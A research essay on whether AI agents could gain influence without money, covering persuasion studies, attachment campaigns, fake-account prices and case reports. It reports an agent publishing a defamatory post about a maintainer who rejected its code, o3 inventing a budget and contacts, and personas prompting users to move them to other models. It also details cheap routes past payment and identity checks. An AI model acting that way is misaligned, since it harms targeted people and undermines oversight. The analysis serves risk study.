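An AI assistant with a side goal could slip its opinions into its users' conversations about other things. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 American voters. They built a general-purpose assistant that ran on DeepSeek and Claude models and gave participants four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against each participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group used an ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

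The single open conversation changed opinion about ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion. When Velez and colleagues translated the results into votes on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted 21% of votes and the hidden persuasion shifted about 1%, too little to distinguish from zero.

One reason was that the assistant had few opportunities to bring up basic income. It found one in only about 3% of conversations, even though the researchers had picked a subject that touches on jobs, money and AI, and paid participants to use the assistant at least ten times a week. After five weeks only a third of the participants had seen any mention of basic income, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home page. By the end, 40% still had not seen one.

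The other reason was that passing remarks have little effect. The assistant typically spent 54 words on basic income in a conversation where it came up, compared with 212 in the open one. Participants who had more of these conversations did not change their minds more, but they rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did and were less willing to keep using it.

These results are somewhat reassuring about assistants with a hidden agenda. However, the researchers changed only the assistant's instructions, and a model trained specifically to persuade might be more effective. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasion. A company with hundreds of millions of users could swing a close election with an effect of this size. A single agent in one office could not rely on reaching so many people, and would have to argue at length with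 the few colleagues whose opinions mattered.

### The experiment on r/changemyview

Researchers have rarely tested AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part. The best-known case involved r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to comments that change their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used 34 accounts to post AI-written comments there without telling anyone. The team posted 1,783 comments in total, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

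The team tried three kinds of comments. The first responded only to the post. For the second, a model guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts and tailored the argument to that profile. The third imitated comments that had won deltas before. A researcher read every comment before it was posted, so the operation was not autonomous.

The accounts won 137 deltas. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the team's draft paper reported that the AI comments persuaded people three to six times as often as human ones. Tailored comments did only slightly better than generic ones, which fits the small gains from personalisation in the British experiments.

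The baseline, the rate at which ordinary users' comments win deltas, is a low standard because many users write only a line or two with little hope of changing anyone's mind. The researchers did not randomly assign posts to human and AI commenters, so some of the gap may come from differences in the posts each group answered. A delta records what a poster said in public that day, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Everyone who posts on the forum has asked for counter-arguments, which makes them one of the easiest audiences online for an agent to reach.

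Reddit had already removed 21 of the 34 accounts when the researchers came forward. The remaining accounts were enough to keep the experiment going for four months, and according to the draft, users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-written. The campaign paid nobody for attention, yet about one person said they had changed their mind for every 13 comments posted. Onlookers may have changed their minds too.

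The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Their rules ban undisclosed AI content, and they said they would have refused permission if asked. They objected that the team had experimented on people without consent and that its accounts had claimed to be, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal action.

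The researchers replied that they could not have tested persuasion realistically if people had known about the test, and that the subject's importance justified breaking the rule. The university's ethics committee had advised them to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, but its advice was not binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. The evidence is therefore a draft that was never peer reviewed. Another team would have great difficulty repeating the work ethically.

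### Why most campaigns change few minds

Studies of real political campaigns usually find much smaller effects. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2018) examined 49 field experiments in which campaigns sent letters, made phone calls or knocked on doors in randomly chosen places or households. Its best estimate was that this contact had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contact many months before the election sometimes changed minds, but the effect had disappeared by election day. Contact worked better in primaries and ballot measures, where voters can't simply follow their party.

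Foreign influence operations seem to do no better. Gregory Eady and colleagues studied nearly 1,500 American Twitter users who had answered surveys during the 2016 election campaign, and worked out which of them could have seen posts by Russia's Internet Research Agency (*Nature Communications*, 2023). They found no meaningful relationship between exposure to these posts and changes in people's attitudes or votes. One percent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and the most exposed were strong Republicans, who already agreed with much of the content. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about four posts a day from Russian influence accounts, compared with 106 from national news outlets.

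Eady and colleagues studied only Twitter, could not assign exposure at random, and could not rule out a very small effect. But they would probably have detected a widespread effect as large as those in the AI experiments.

The two sets of results are compatible because they measure different things. The AI experiments measure the effect on a person who is exposed to one side of an argument for nine minutes, usually about a policy they have seldom considered, and answers questions straight afterwards. The campaign studies measure the effect on everyone the campaign tried to reach, including people who threw the letter away, and count votes cast weeks later, after the other side has also made its case. If one person in 113 talks to an agent and the effect on that person is 1.9 points after several months, the average effect on the whole group is less than 0.02 points, which is too small to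 detect in a survey of 1,500 people with a margin of error of about 2.5 points.

Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that the number of people who see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), and expect most people to keep consuming little political news even when AI is widespread.

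An agent does not always need a mass audience. The county quarry is close to the best case for an agent trying to persuade people, because few residents have a settled opinion about it, no party tells them what to think, and hardly anyone is arguing the other side. If the council votes next week, it hardly matters that the effect will fade by spring. The agent may also need to persuade only five or six councillors, who have more reason than most people to discuss a quarry at length with a stranger.

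## From belief to loyalty and action

A councillor may still vote for the quarry after an AI agent has convinced her that it is a bad idea, because her party wants it or she owes a colleague a favour. Leverage comes from the last two of the six steps, earning loyalty and obtaining action, and researchers know much less about these than about persuasion. Most of the evidence comes from a few incidents in which people did something for an AI system, or because of one, without pay.

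### Agreement, attachment and obedience

People may follow an AI system's requests out of agreement, attachment or obedience. Someone who agrees acts because the action seems right, and would do the same if a neighbour had made the argument. Someone attached to the system wants to keep talking to it, so they may do it a favour without caring much about the reason. Someone who obeys need not feel agreement or attachment. They follow an instruction because it seems to come from somebody entitled to give it, as the schools in Lima reportedly did when they received an email in the name of the education authority.

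Agreement covers only one subject, so an AI agent that has persuaded a resident about a quarry must start again when it needs help with a bypass. Attachment to the agent carries over from one request to the next. Obedience also carries over, but it ends as soon as somebody checks who sent the instruction.

Private conversation builds attachment better than posts do, because every reader of a post gets the same text and the author learns nothing about most of them. In a private conversation, an AI can respond to what a person has just confided, mention it again a week later and be available at any hour. After a few months they have a shared history, which the person would lose by leaving. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) cites a 12-week study of 25 chatbot users whose relationships with the software mostly developed gradually, as they kept talking to it. An attached person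 also comes back, so it matters less that the effect of a single conversation fades.

### Trials of relationship-seeking

The UK's AI Security Institute divides an AI system's ability to influence people into three capabilities. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen defines deception as deliberately misinforming a user, and persuasion as directly convincing them to believe or do something. Relationship-seeking means encouraging users to treat the AI as a social partner, for example by mirroring their emotions. A system can combine these, for instance by using what a user has confided in it to choose a more convincing argument.

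In a trial led by the institute's Hannah Kirk, 3,500 people talked to AI models over a month. The researchers made some versions seek a relationship more than others by using steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. As the month went on, participants wanted more of the AI's company but enjoyed it less. They became most attached to versions that sought a relationship only moderately, so a gushing agent might do worse than a merely friendly one. Emotional conversations lifted people's mood immediately but brought no lasting benefit.

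In 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a four-week trial that randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot and conversation. Whichever version they had, the people who used the chatbot most were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than the reverse.

Neither trial tested whether attached people would do anything for the AI. The institute's research on deception comes closer. In games with 16,000 participants, AI systems were better than humans at getting people to reveal secret information, even though the participants had an incentive to keep it from an AI. Revealing a secret in a game has little consequence, but an employee who revealed a password could do real damage.

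### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

The best-documented case of people acting out of attachment to an AI model followed OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, and Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI gave no transition period. Some users felt they had lost a friend rather than just a tool. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes in which a user said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restored the model for paying users and promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

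*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts by 381 accounts on X between 6 and 14 August. About 27% expressed attachment to the model and 13% described relying on it as a tool; some did both. Lai argues that the forced removal turned these separate grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. Some of the anger was therefore about OpenAI's conduct, and removing any popular feature might have provoked a milder version of it.

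OpenAI also had a commercial reason to reinstate GPT-4o. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, reports that customers were cancelling their subscriptions. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to adapt their work and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It had already made its newer models warmer, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. If that figure includes free accounts, which had no access to GPT-4o, the share among paying customers was higher.

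The #keep4o campaigners tried again, accusing OpenAI in their *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) of breaking its promises, including the one about notice. Fortune (2026) reported that when Altman appeared on a live podcast, a host said thousands of messages about GPT-4o were arriving in the chat. Wu collected 61,846 posts that used the campaign's hashtag from August 2025 to the end of March 2026 and had received 58.4 million views in total. Posting peaked around the model's retirement in February, but OpenAI went ahead with it. Four days later, the company also withdrew the version that outside developers had been using to get the same model.

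So the campaign failed when it was loudest. In August, it was supported by many ordinary customers who had just been unpleasantly surprised. By February, most of them had moved on, and OpenAI could do without the rest. The posts in Wu's collection came from 6,270 accounts, an average of ten each, which suggests a fairly small and very committed group.

There is little sign that GPT-4o sought this result. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote in August that he had received many private messages asking for the model's return, and that GPT-4o had clearly written a lot of them (Kellogg (2025) reproduces the post). The simplest explanation is that people asked the model to help write their messages. Nobody has shown that it suggested the campaign or coordinated what it told different users.

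However, a model may benefit from users' attachment without trying to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its withdrawal. Developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and Gausen worries that this selects for features that please users at first but harm them later. Such training could also select for attachment. A company might then find it hard to retire a model with serious faults, because the people most affected by those faults would defend it.

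### People who spread text for AI personas

Some users gave AI systems far more time than posting a complaint takes. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez searched by hand through hundreds if not thousands of Reddit accounts, by her estimate. She found a recurring pattern that began on a large scale in April 2025, nearly always with ChatGPT and usually with GPT-4o. A user would announce that their AI had "awakened" as a persona, which typically wrote in mystical language about spirals and consciousness. The user's earlier interests then disappeared from the account, and the AI wrote most of the posts.

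Many of these users took on projects for the persona. They published "seeds", prompts meant to bring out similar personas in other people's chatbots, and "spores", which store a persona's description so someone can restart it elsewhere. Others founded forums, campaigned for AI rights or posted long manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to enter the training data of future models. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half produced the kind of persona she was looking for.

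Her examples are good evidence that some people do this, but they don't show how common it is, because she gives no count of cases and searched for such accounts instead of drawing a sample. She names heavy drug use, mental illness and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she had no comparison group. People with those traits may simply write about themselves more openly on Reddit.

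It is also unclear whether the users or the AI led these conversations. Lopez found only a few transcripts of the original conversations, and in those the user had often begun with a seed, a prompt for an awakened AI, and so presumably wanted one. She is struck that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes, but most of them were talking to the same model and could read one another's prompts, which might be enough to explain the similarity.

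Lopez thinks the personas were mostly not malicious and that the behaviour spread because it happened to be good at spreading. A reader objected that she had left out what the users believed. If they thought a conscious being was trapped in the chatbot, publishing its messages was ordinary altruism, however mistaken. Lopez agreed that many acted from altruism and curiosity, but added that the AI had also given them an inflated sense of their own importance. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up post, says that the talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive and asks what predictions follow from it.

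This unpaid work seems to have brought the personas few outside readers. Ordinary forums soon removed the posts, so users set up their own, where personas sometimes held long conversations with each other. The activity declined noticeably after OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August. Some users had already given up, most often because the AI had told them a lie that was too blatant.

### The AI Village event

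The AI Village is a public experiment in which several AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue long-term goals while visitors watch and talk to them. In May 2025 the organisers let the agents choose a goal. The agents decided to write a story and, after some prompting from the staff and a suggestion from Twitter, to celebrate it with 100 people in person.

AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* reports that much of the planning went badly. In 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues. One venue wanted $7,500, but the agents had no money, because OpenAI's o3 had made up their budget. o3 also invented a list of 93 contacts, and all four agents spent four days looking for it, although visitors kept telling them it didn't exist. AI Village's staff eventually told the agents to give up on venues and choose a park, and found somebody to livestream the event.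 Visitors to the chat offered to make phone calls and coached the agents through puzzles meant to keep out bots.

Twenty-three people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June. Larissa Schiavo, who had seen one of the agents ask for a volunteer on Twitter, read the story aloud. In *PRIMARY HOPE*, Schiavo recalls that she knew most of the people there, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, although one person said they had flown in from Texas. The agent that promoted the event had a little over 400 Twitter followers when the organisers wrote about it the following month. Schiavo and her friends nearby probably contributed more to the turnout than those followers did.

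Schiavo worked with Eleos AI Research, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious or deserve moral consideration, so she was more sympathetic than most people. She says she volunteered mainly out of curiosity, and partly to set an example of people cooperating with AI. While waiting for her reply, the agents described her in their notes as their "PRIMARY HOPE". She tries hard not to treat AI systems as people, but reading this flattered her as well as filling her with dread, and she came away liking Claude more.

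She spent an evening helping and later offered to buy supplies for a second event. The agents tried to order her a pizza as a thank-you but couldn't because they had no credit card. A running group nearby then happened to give away three leftover pizzas.

Curiosity of this kind may wear off. AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, which the agents wrote, reports that 15 people attended another San Francisco event about a year later. The models had become far more capable by then, which suggests that something other than capability limited the turnout.

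### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, another agent tried to get what it wanted by damaging someone's reputation. The agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, software that lets an AI model operate a computer and online accounts. It had submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the project had reserved that task for human beginners. The agent then looked into his past work and published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice. According to Willison (2026), it replied to the rejection with a link to the post and told him to judge the code instead of the coder.

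The project did not accept the code. On the page where the agent posted its link, readers gave its comment 7 thumbs up and 245 thumbs down, according to the Longterm Wiki. The maintainers later decided the change was too fragile to be worth making in any case.

Readers elsewhere were more sympathetic to the post. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where people had linked to its post rather than to his account or the full discussion. As the target, he may have noticed hostile comments more than friendly ones. Still, the accusation plausibly worked best on people who had heard only one side. The news site Ars Technica added to the confusion by publishing quotations from him that an AI tool had made up, and later withdrew the article.

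Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a reply, and it largely succeeded. He considers himself unusually well prepared, because he understood how such agents work and had already removed his personal details from data brokers' files. A volunteer with less time or more to hide might have accepted the code to make the trouble stop. The agent would then have gained influence through fear, even if the volunteer neither agreed with it nor felt attached to it.

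The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and said they usually told the agent to deal with comments on its own. The file that set the agent's personality contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down when it was right. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instructions, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

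Part of his evidence is that the post appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, which no person could have kept up. Software was very likely running the account, but the operator could have sent the software a message at any point.

### The copied activist

The people in these cases could generally find out that they were dealing with an AI. But in the operation linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, Claude impersonated an activist, and the activist's contacts apparently did not know this. According to Anthropic, the operators had Claude chat with the contacts and also used the copied accounts to send an invented news headline to more than 30 contacts at once.

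The operators also collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, politics and arrest history. They analysed about 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people. Anthropic describes recruitment inside Iran as one of the operation's aims, but does not report that anyone joined, passed on information or took part in a protest.

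These people already trusted the activist, so Claude did not have to earn their trust. Impersonating him could save an agent months of conversation, but the agent would lose that trust as soon as the real man warned his friends. The contacts were taking a much larger risk than Schiavo or the GPT-4o campaigners. Iran treats the organisation as a terrorist group, so a person could go to prison for helping it, even if they thought they were doing a favour for a friend.

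| Case | Did the AI seek the result? | Did people know it was an AI? | What did it cost them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o campaign | No evidence that it did, though it wrote some of the messages | Yes | A post or a cancelled subscription |
| AI personas on Reddit | Unclear | Yes, though many seem to have thought it was conscious | Months of spare time and, in a few cases, their mental health |
| AI Village event | Yes, after the staff asked it to choose a goal | Yes | An evening, plus a flight for one person |
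| Attack on Shambaugh | Probably | Shambaugh did, and the post made it fairly clear to others | A comment for supporters, hours of work for Shambaugh |
| Copied activist | No, its operators did | Apparently not | No known action, but a risk of prison |

### Many admirers or a few helpers

The Reddit users gave the most, but it is unclear whether the AI had a goal in their case. The agents that clearly had a goal got an evening in a park and some supportive comments. This fits the view that people's devotion to a chatbot does not let it direct events. GPT-4o's admirers wanted GPT-4o back, and there is no reason to think they would have lobbied a county council on an unrelated issue because it asked them to. Even on the one subject they cared about, they could not change OpenAI's mind a second time. A popular model also holds millions of separate conversations, which do not form a plan unless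 something coordinates them.

The opposing view is that an AI needs only a few committed helpers, provided they can do something useful. Schiavo gave the agents a voice, a physical presence and most of their audience. Another helper might have a bank card, an identity document or a job at the right company. Trusting the same AI might also lead people to work together who normally would not.

Helpers can also protect an AI from being shut out. Lopez found users moving personas from ChatGPT to other companies' models, often at the AI's suggestion. After the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companions on other services, according to research by Jaime Banks that Lai cites. A ban might therefore only delay an agent that has a loyal user, even if it would permanently stop one working alone.

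The number of people the AI talks to partly determines which view is closer to the truth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in 100 regular users becomes devoted to an AI, that one in 200 of those devoted users has a job or skill the AI needs, and that one in ten of that group would take a serious risk for it. That leaves one regular user in 200,000. An agent with 1,000 regular contacts would have about a 0.5% chance of finding such a person. A model with 100 million regular users would have about 500 such people among them, but it would have to recognise them and pursue the same aim in each conversation.

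An agent could improve its odds by choosing its contacts, as the operators of the Iranian account did. If it befriended thirty people who all had useful jobs, such as officials, its chance would rise to about 3% under the same assumptions.

The share of devoted people who would take a serious risk is the least certain of these numbers. Some people attached to chatbots have done extreme things. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a Replika companion, which had encouraged him, but he had brought the plan to the chatbot himself. An AI with its own goal would have to get people to take such risks for something they didn't already want, and none of the cases here shows an AI doing that.

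## What the free route still costs

The AI Village agents could not order a pizza without a credit card, but the organisers did pay for their models and computers. In the strict version of the free route, nobody pays for anything, so an agent would need a free source for each of seven inputs.

| Input | What an agent could get free | Who else might pay | When it meets a payment check |
|---|---|---|---|
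| Model access | Free chatbot accounts with usage limits | The agent's operator or employer | When it takes out a subscription |
| Computing | A machine already running for another purpose | The machine's owner | When it rents a server |
| Phone numbers | One number, if a person lends it | An operator who buys numbers in bulk | Often only when it buys cryptocurrency |
| Internet addresses | The address its machine already uses | The operator | When it rents more |
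| Domains | A page on somebody else's site | A supporter | When it registers its own name |
| Staff | Its own labour, and volunteers | A client or government | When it pays wages |
| Promotion | Its own posts, and shares by readers | A client or supporter | When it buys advertising |

The free sources could support one account and a small website. That might be enough for an agent to write to thirty officials, but it would soon need money to pose as a thousand residents.

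### Models and computing

Access to a good model costs very little. All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that the invoices from the Central African Republic were for basic subscriptions to ChatGPT and Claude, at a little over €20 a month each. The payments went through although the billing address was a building of tourist flats in Madrid and one invoice was in the name of a Frenchman who had worked at the embassy in Bangui. Media outlets tied to Politology had run a smear campaign against him. But the invoices also listed two email addresses, which led the investigators to Politology's coordinator in the country. OpenAI then linked the subscriptions to a group of accounts and suspended the accounts.

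Getting articles published cost Politology far more. In *Propaganda Machine*, Peruchon and Layan (2026) analysed leaked documents that put the network's budget at nearly $7.3 million for the first ten months of 2024. It often spent more than $300,000 a month placing articles. A journalist in the Central African Republic got $50 per article, and three articles earned him more than his usual monthly salary. Prices reached $600 in Benin, $2,500 in Argentina and $10,000 for an article on Libya. The network reportedly had 98 operatives in May 2024. Buying all of them both AI subscriptions would have cost about €4,000 a month, less than 2% of what the network often paid for articles.

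An agent using an open-weight model needs no subscription, only a machine and electricity. But a large model needs specialised hardware. Most operators would have to rent it, which brings back the payment check.

A developer can't cut off an agent's access to an open-weight model that the agent runs itself. If the agent runs the model on a rented server, the hosting company can shut it down, but may not know what the agent is writing. If the model runs on the operator's own computer, only the operator or someone who seizes or disconnects the machine can stop it.

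Anthropic reports that a consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards for Mali's state intelligence service. The system runs on locally installed models, so banning the consultant's account could not switch it off. Banned users can also move to another company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links an influence operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to the people behind "A2Z", an operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before.

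Some criminals run AI at other people's expense. Anthropic found that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, had stolen a key to a company's AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Thieves pay nothing for this computing, but their access lasts only until the victim notices.

### The price of a thousand accounts

Each fake account usually needs its own phone verification. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, published in Science in December 2025, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of these verifications in 197 countries and on more than 500 platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

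| Country or platform | One verification | 1,000 verifications |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| United States | $0.26 | $260 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | $100 |
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |
| WhatsApp | $1.02 | $1,020 |
| Telegram | $0.89 | $890 |
| TikTok | $0.11 | $110 |
| X | $0.10 | $100 |
| Instagram | $0.10 | $100 |

Each country's figure is an average across platforms, and each platform's figure is an average across countries. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs were "absolutely trivial".

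When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large provider and over 90% with another. If a buyer paid the average American price for every attempt, 1,000 working accounts would cost about $1,240 from the first provider and at most $290 from the second. The real difference is probably smaller, because the less reliable provider is likely to charge less.

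Platforms also remove accounts later. In the NATO test, 18% of the fake accounts on X survived five weeks. At that rate, an operator would have to open about 5,600 accounts to keep 1,000, which would cost about $560 at ten cents each. Removals therefore raise the price of a lasting X account more than fivefold, but only to about 56 cents. On TikTok, where 96% survived, 1,000 lasting accounts would cost about $115. These figures leave out internet addresses and the work of running the accounts.

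Ready-made accounts can be cheaper still. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that they cost an average of about one euro cent on Instagram and X and 72 cents on VKontakte. They think higher prices partly reflect a platform's stronger efforts to stop fake accounts, which fits VKontakte's high removal rate.

National rules seem to affect prices too. The Cambridge team attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules. Such rules protect a country best on WhatsApp and Telegram, where users can see which country a number comes from. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices in the country holding the election rose by an average of 15% for WhatsApp and 12% for Telegram. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram, where an account registered in Russia can comment on an American election without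 most readers noticing where it is from.

An agent with no means of paying cannot pay $80 any more than it can pay $4,930. The sellers in the NATO study mainly took cryptocurrency, which anyone can hold in a digital wallet without a bank account. Exchanges that sell cryptocurrency for ordinary money usually check the buyer's identity, but an agent could avoid that check by receiving coins from somebody else.

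### Who paid for what

| Operation | Who paid | What the money was for |
|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark | The Russian operators | Wages at its research centre |
| Politology in the Central African Republic | The Russian network | Placed articles, part of a radio station's costs, AI subscriptions |
| Iranian content factory | A network tied to a state propaganda office | Promotion on more than 100 channels |
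| UAE network | An operator linked to government officials | About 300 fake influencer accounts |
| French agency | Clients whom Anthropic could not identify | Political coverage on fake news sites |
| Turkish company | Its clients | Access to a platform for manipulating elections |
| Recruitment in Syria | A China-based operator | Payments offered for information on military units |

Most of this money was for people or distribution. According to Johnson, the operators at Dark Clark's research centre discussed wage scales and whom to hire or dismiss. They used AI to help write about their payroll, but it did not replace their staff.

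Even a state with friendly media may pay for promotion. An Iranian content factory called "Catapult" belonged to an operation run from a seminary in Mashhad. Dozens of activists rewrote public reports by Iran's security services under personas with no visible connection to those services. The operation then paid to promote the rewritten reports on Iranian platforms, including channels tied to the Revolutionary Guards.

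In the UAE case, the operator paid for the network of fake influencers, though Anthropic does not say how much the accounts cost. Internal reports nevertheless called the network's "independence" its "greatest strategic asset". Claude had standing instructions to work towards dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide, in a file that named senior UAE officials as the intended recipients of the work. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted nearly identical graphics about the Brotherhood in Sudan under one hashtag. The operator also set up a front organisation that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and compiled files on 18 members of the European Parliament.

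The French and Turkish companies received money as well as spending it. An AI agent could in principle sell its services in the same way and use the income to buy accounts. But most clients would want a contract or an invoice, and the agent would need somewhere to receive payment.

The Syrian case involved a much more dangerous request. A China-based operator, possibly a contractor for state security, wanted information on ethnic Uyghur units that had recently joined the new Syrian army. The operator extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels, and used Claude to pick out people who had money troubles, were separated from their families or had lost faith in their cause. The operator knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote the opening messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies and played an "expert" who checked whether the deception was convincing.

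Despite all this help with persuasion, the operator offered to pay for the information. This suggests that the operator didn't want to rely on persuasion alone when asking people to inform on armed units, though one case cannot show that persuasion alone would have failed. The operator also looked for targets with relatives in Xinjiang. Anthropic notes that using those relatives as leverage would require help from China's domestic security services, which an agent acting alone would not have.

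### Wide reach without paying for it

Every operation known to have reached a wide audience paid for something, but some are not known to have paid the people who spread the message.

The closest example is Bogus Bylines, in which outlets published almost 100 articles by invented journalists. OpenAI's account mentions no payments to the outlets. But OpenAI thought the activity resembled a commercial operation for hire, so somebody was probably paying the people who wrote the pitches. An agent running on a computer already in use for something else might repeat much of the operation at no extra cost.

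The email to schools in Lima must have cost almost nothing to send, and the resulting story put Dark Clark in Category Five. A fake British letter that Politology produced before Namibia's 2024 election may have been similarly cheap. It accused Britain of secretly financing Namibia's opposition in return for oil benefits. The network estimated that the story reached 1.7 million people on social media, and it prompted an official denial. The people who made that estimate wanted to impress their superiors, and Peruchon and Layan warn that the documents exaggerate successes. In both cases, salaried staff had also spent time learning which forged message would work.

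As far as anyone knows, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh spent nothing on promotion, and its post still became international news. But its operator had to provide the model and the computing power. Much of the attention came from the novelty of an AI attacking a person, which a later agent could not count on.

Advertising is a much more dependable way to get views. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on ads run through fake accounts they had bought and got 206,234 views, or nearly 1,600 per euro. The ads received only 200 likes, and some of the views may have been automated. Even so, they did better than the unpaid networks that OpenAI and Anthropic described. The check did not stop the researchers from paying for the ads or running them, even though the accounts were fake.

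### Truth Terminal

An agent with an audience may be able to make money from it. Truth Terminal, a chatbot created by the AI researcher Andy Ayrey, posts on X under its own name and became known for a mock religion based on an obscene internet joke. The account eventually gained more than 200,000 followers, but its first large payment came from a single reader.

That reader was the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. In July 2024, after a public exchange about terms, he sent about $50,000 in bitcoin to a wallet address the bot had posted. Index.vn's *AI bot that posts unusual content receives $50,000 in Bitcoin* reports that the grant had no conditions and that the bot first asked about buying a yacht.

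In October an anonymous person created a cryptocurrency called GOAT, inspired by the bot's posts, and sent some of it to the bot's wallet. After an X user encouraged the bot to talk about the coin, the bot began promoting it, and the price rose sharply. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* reports that the coin's total market value was more than $150 million on a Monday and $225 million the next day. *Truth Terminal* (Horowitz and Andreessen, 2024) puts it at $300 million soon afterwards.

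These totals multiply the latest price by the number of coins in existence, so they don't show how much buyers had spent or how much the bot owned. According to IQ.wiki, the bot's holdings rose to more than $832,000, including 1.93 million GOAT. Selling that much GOAT quickly could have pushed the price down.

It is unclear how much the grant contributed. Horowitz and Andreessen write that it sparked the bot's ambition to launch a token. But International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* says the bot announced such a plan before Andreessen sent the money, and someone else created GOAT. The traders were also betting on the token's price, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence that an agent could raise money for a cause that offered no profit.

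Ayrey controlled the wallet and said he would transfer it to a legal entity. He told people that the bot's posts were its own, but he filtered them before they went out. He described the bot as only semi-autonomous. Andreessen's firm, a16z, also supports the project through Ayrey. Its *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* lists him as a grant recipient, with the bot's account name in brackets. Truth Terminal therefore shows that an AI's posts can attract money, but not that an AI can hold or spend it without human help.

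An agent that controlled its own wallet could receive a gift like Andreessen's without a bank and spend it with any seller who accepts cryptocurrency. At the average American price, $50,000 would pay for about 190,000 account verifications. The agent would still face an identity check if it converted the coins into dollars through a regulated exchange, and it would have trouble paying suppliers who take only cards or bank transfers.

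### When supporters pay

An agent with an audience can avoid payment checks if a supporter buys what it needs, as Larissa Schiavo offered to do for the AI Village's second event. If a resident who opposes the quarry pays a printer for leaflets, the bank checks the resident, who passes, and the agent never handles the money. This works best for single purchases that would look normal on the supporter's bank statement.

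Raising money from supporters only postpones the agent's identity check. Fundraising sites usually require a named person with a bank account to collect the donations. Even if the agent receives cryptocurrency, it may have to pass a check when exchanging or spending the funds. Larger sums also attract more questions.

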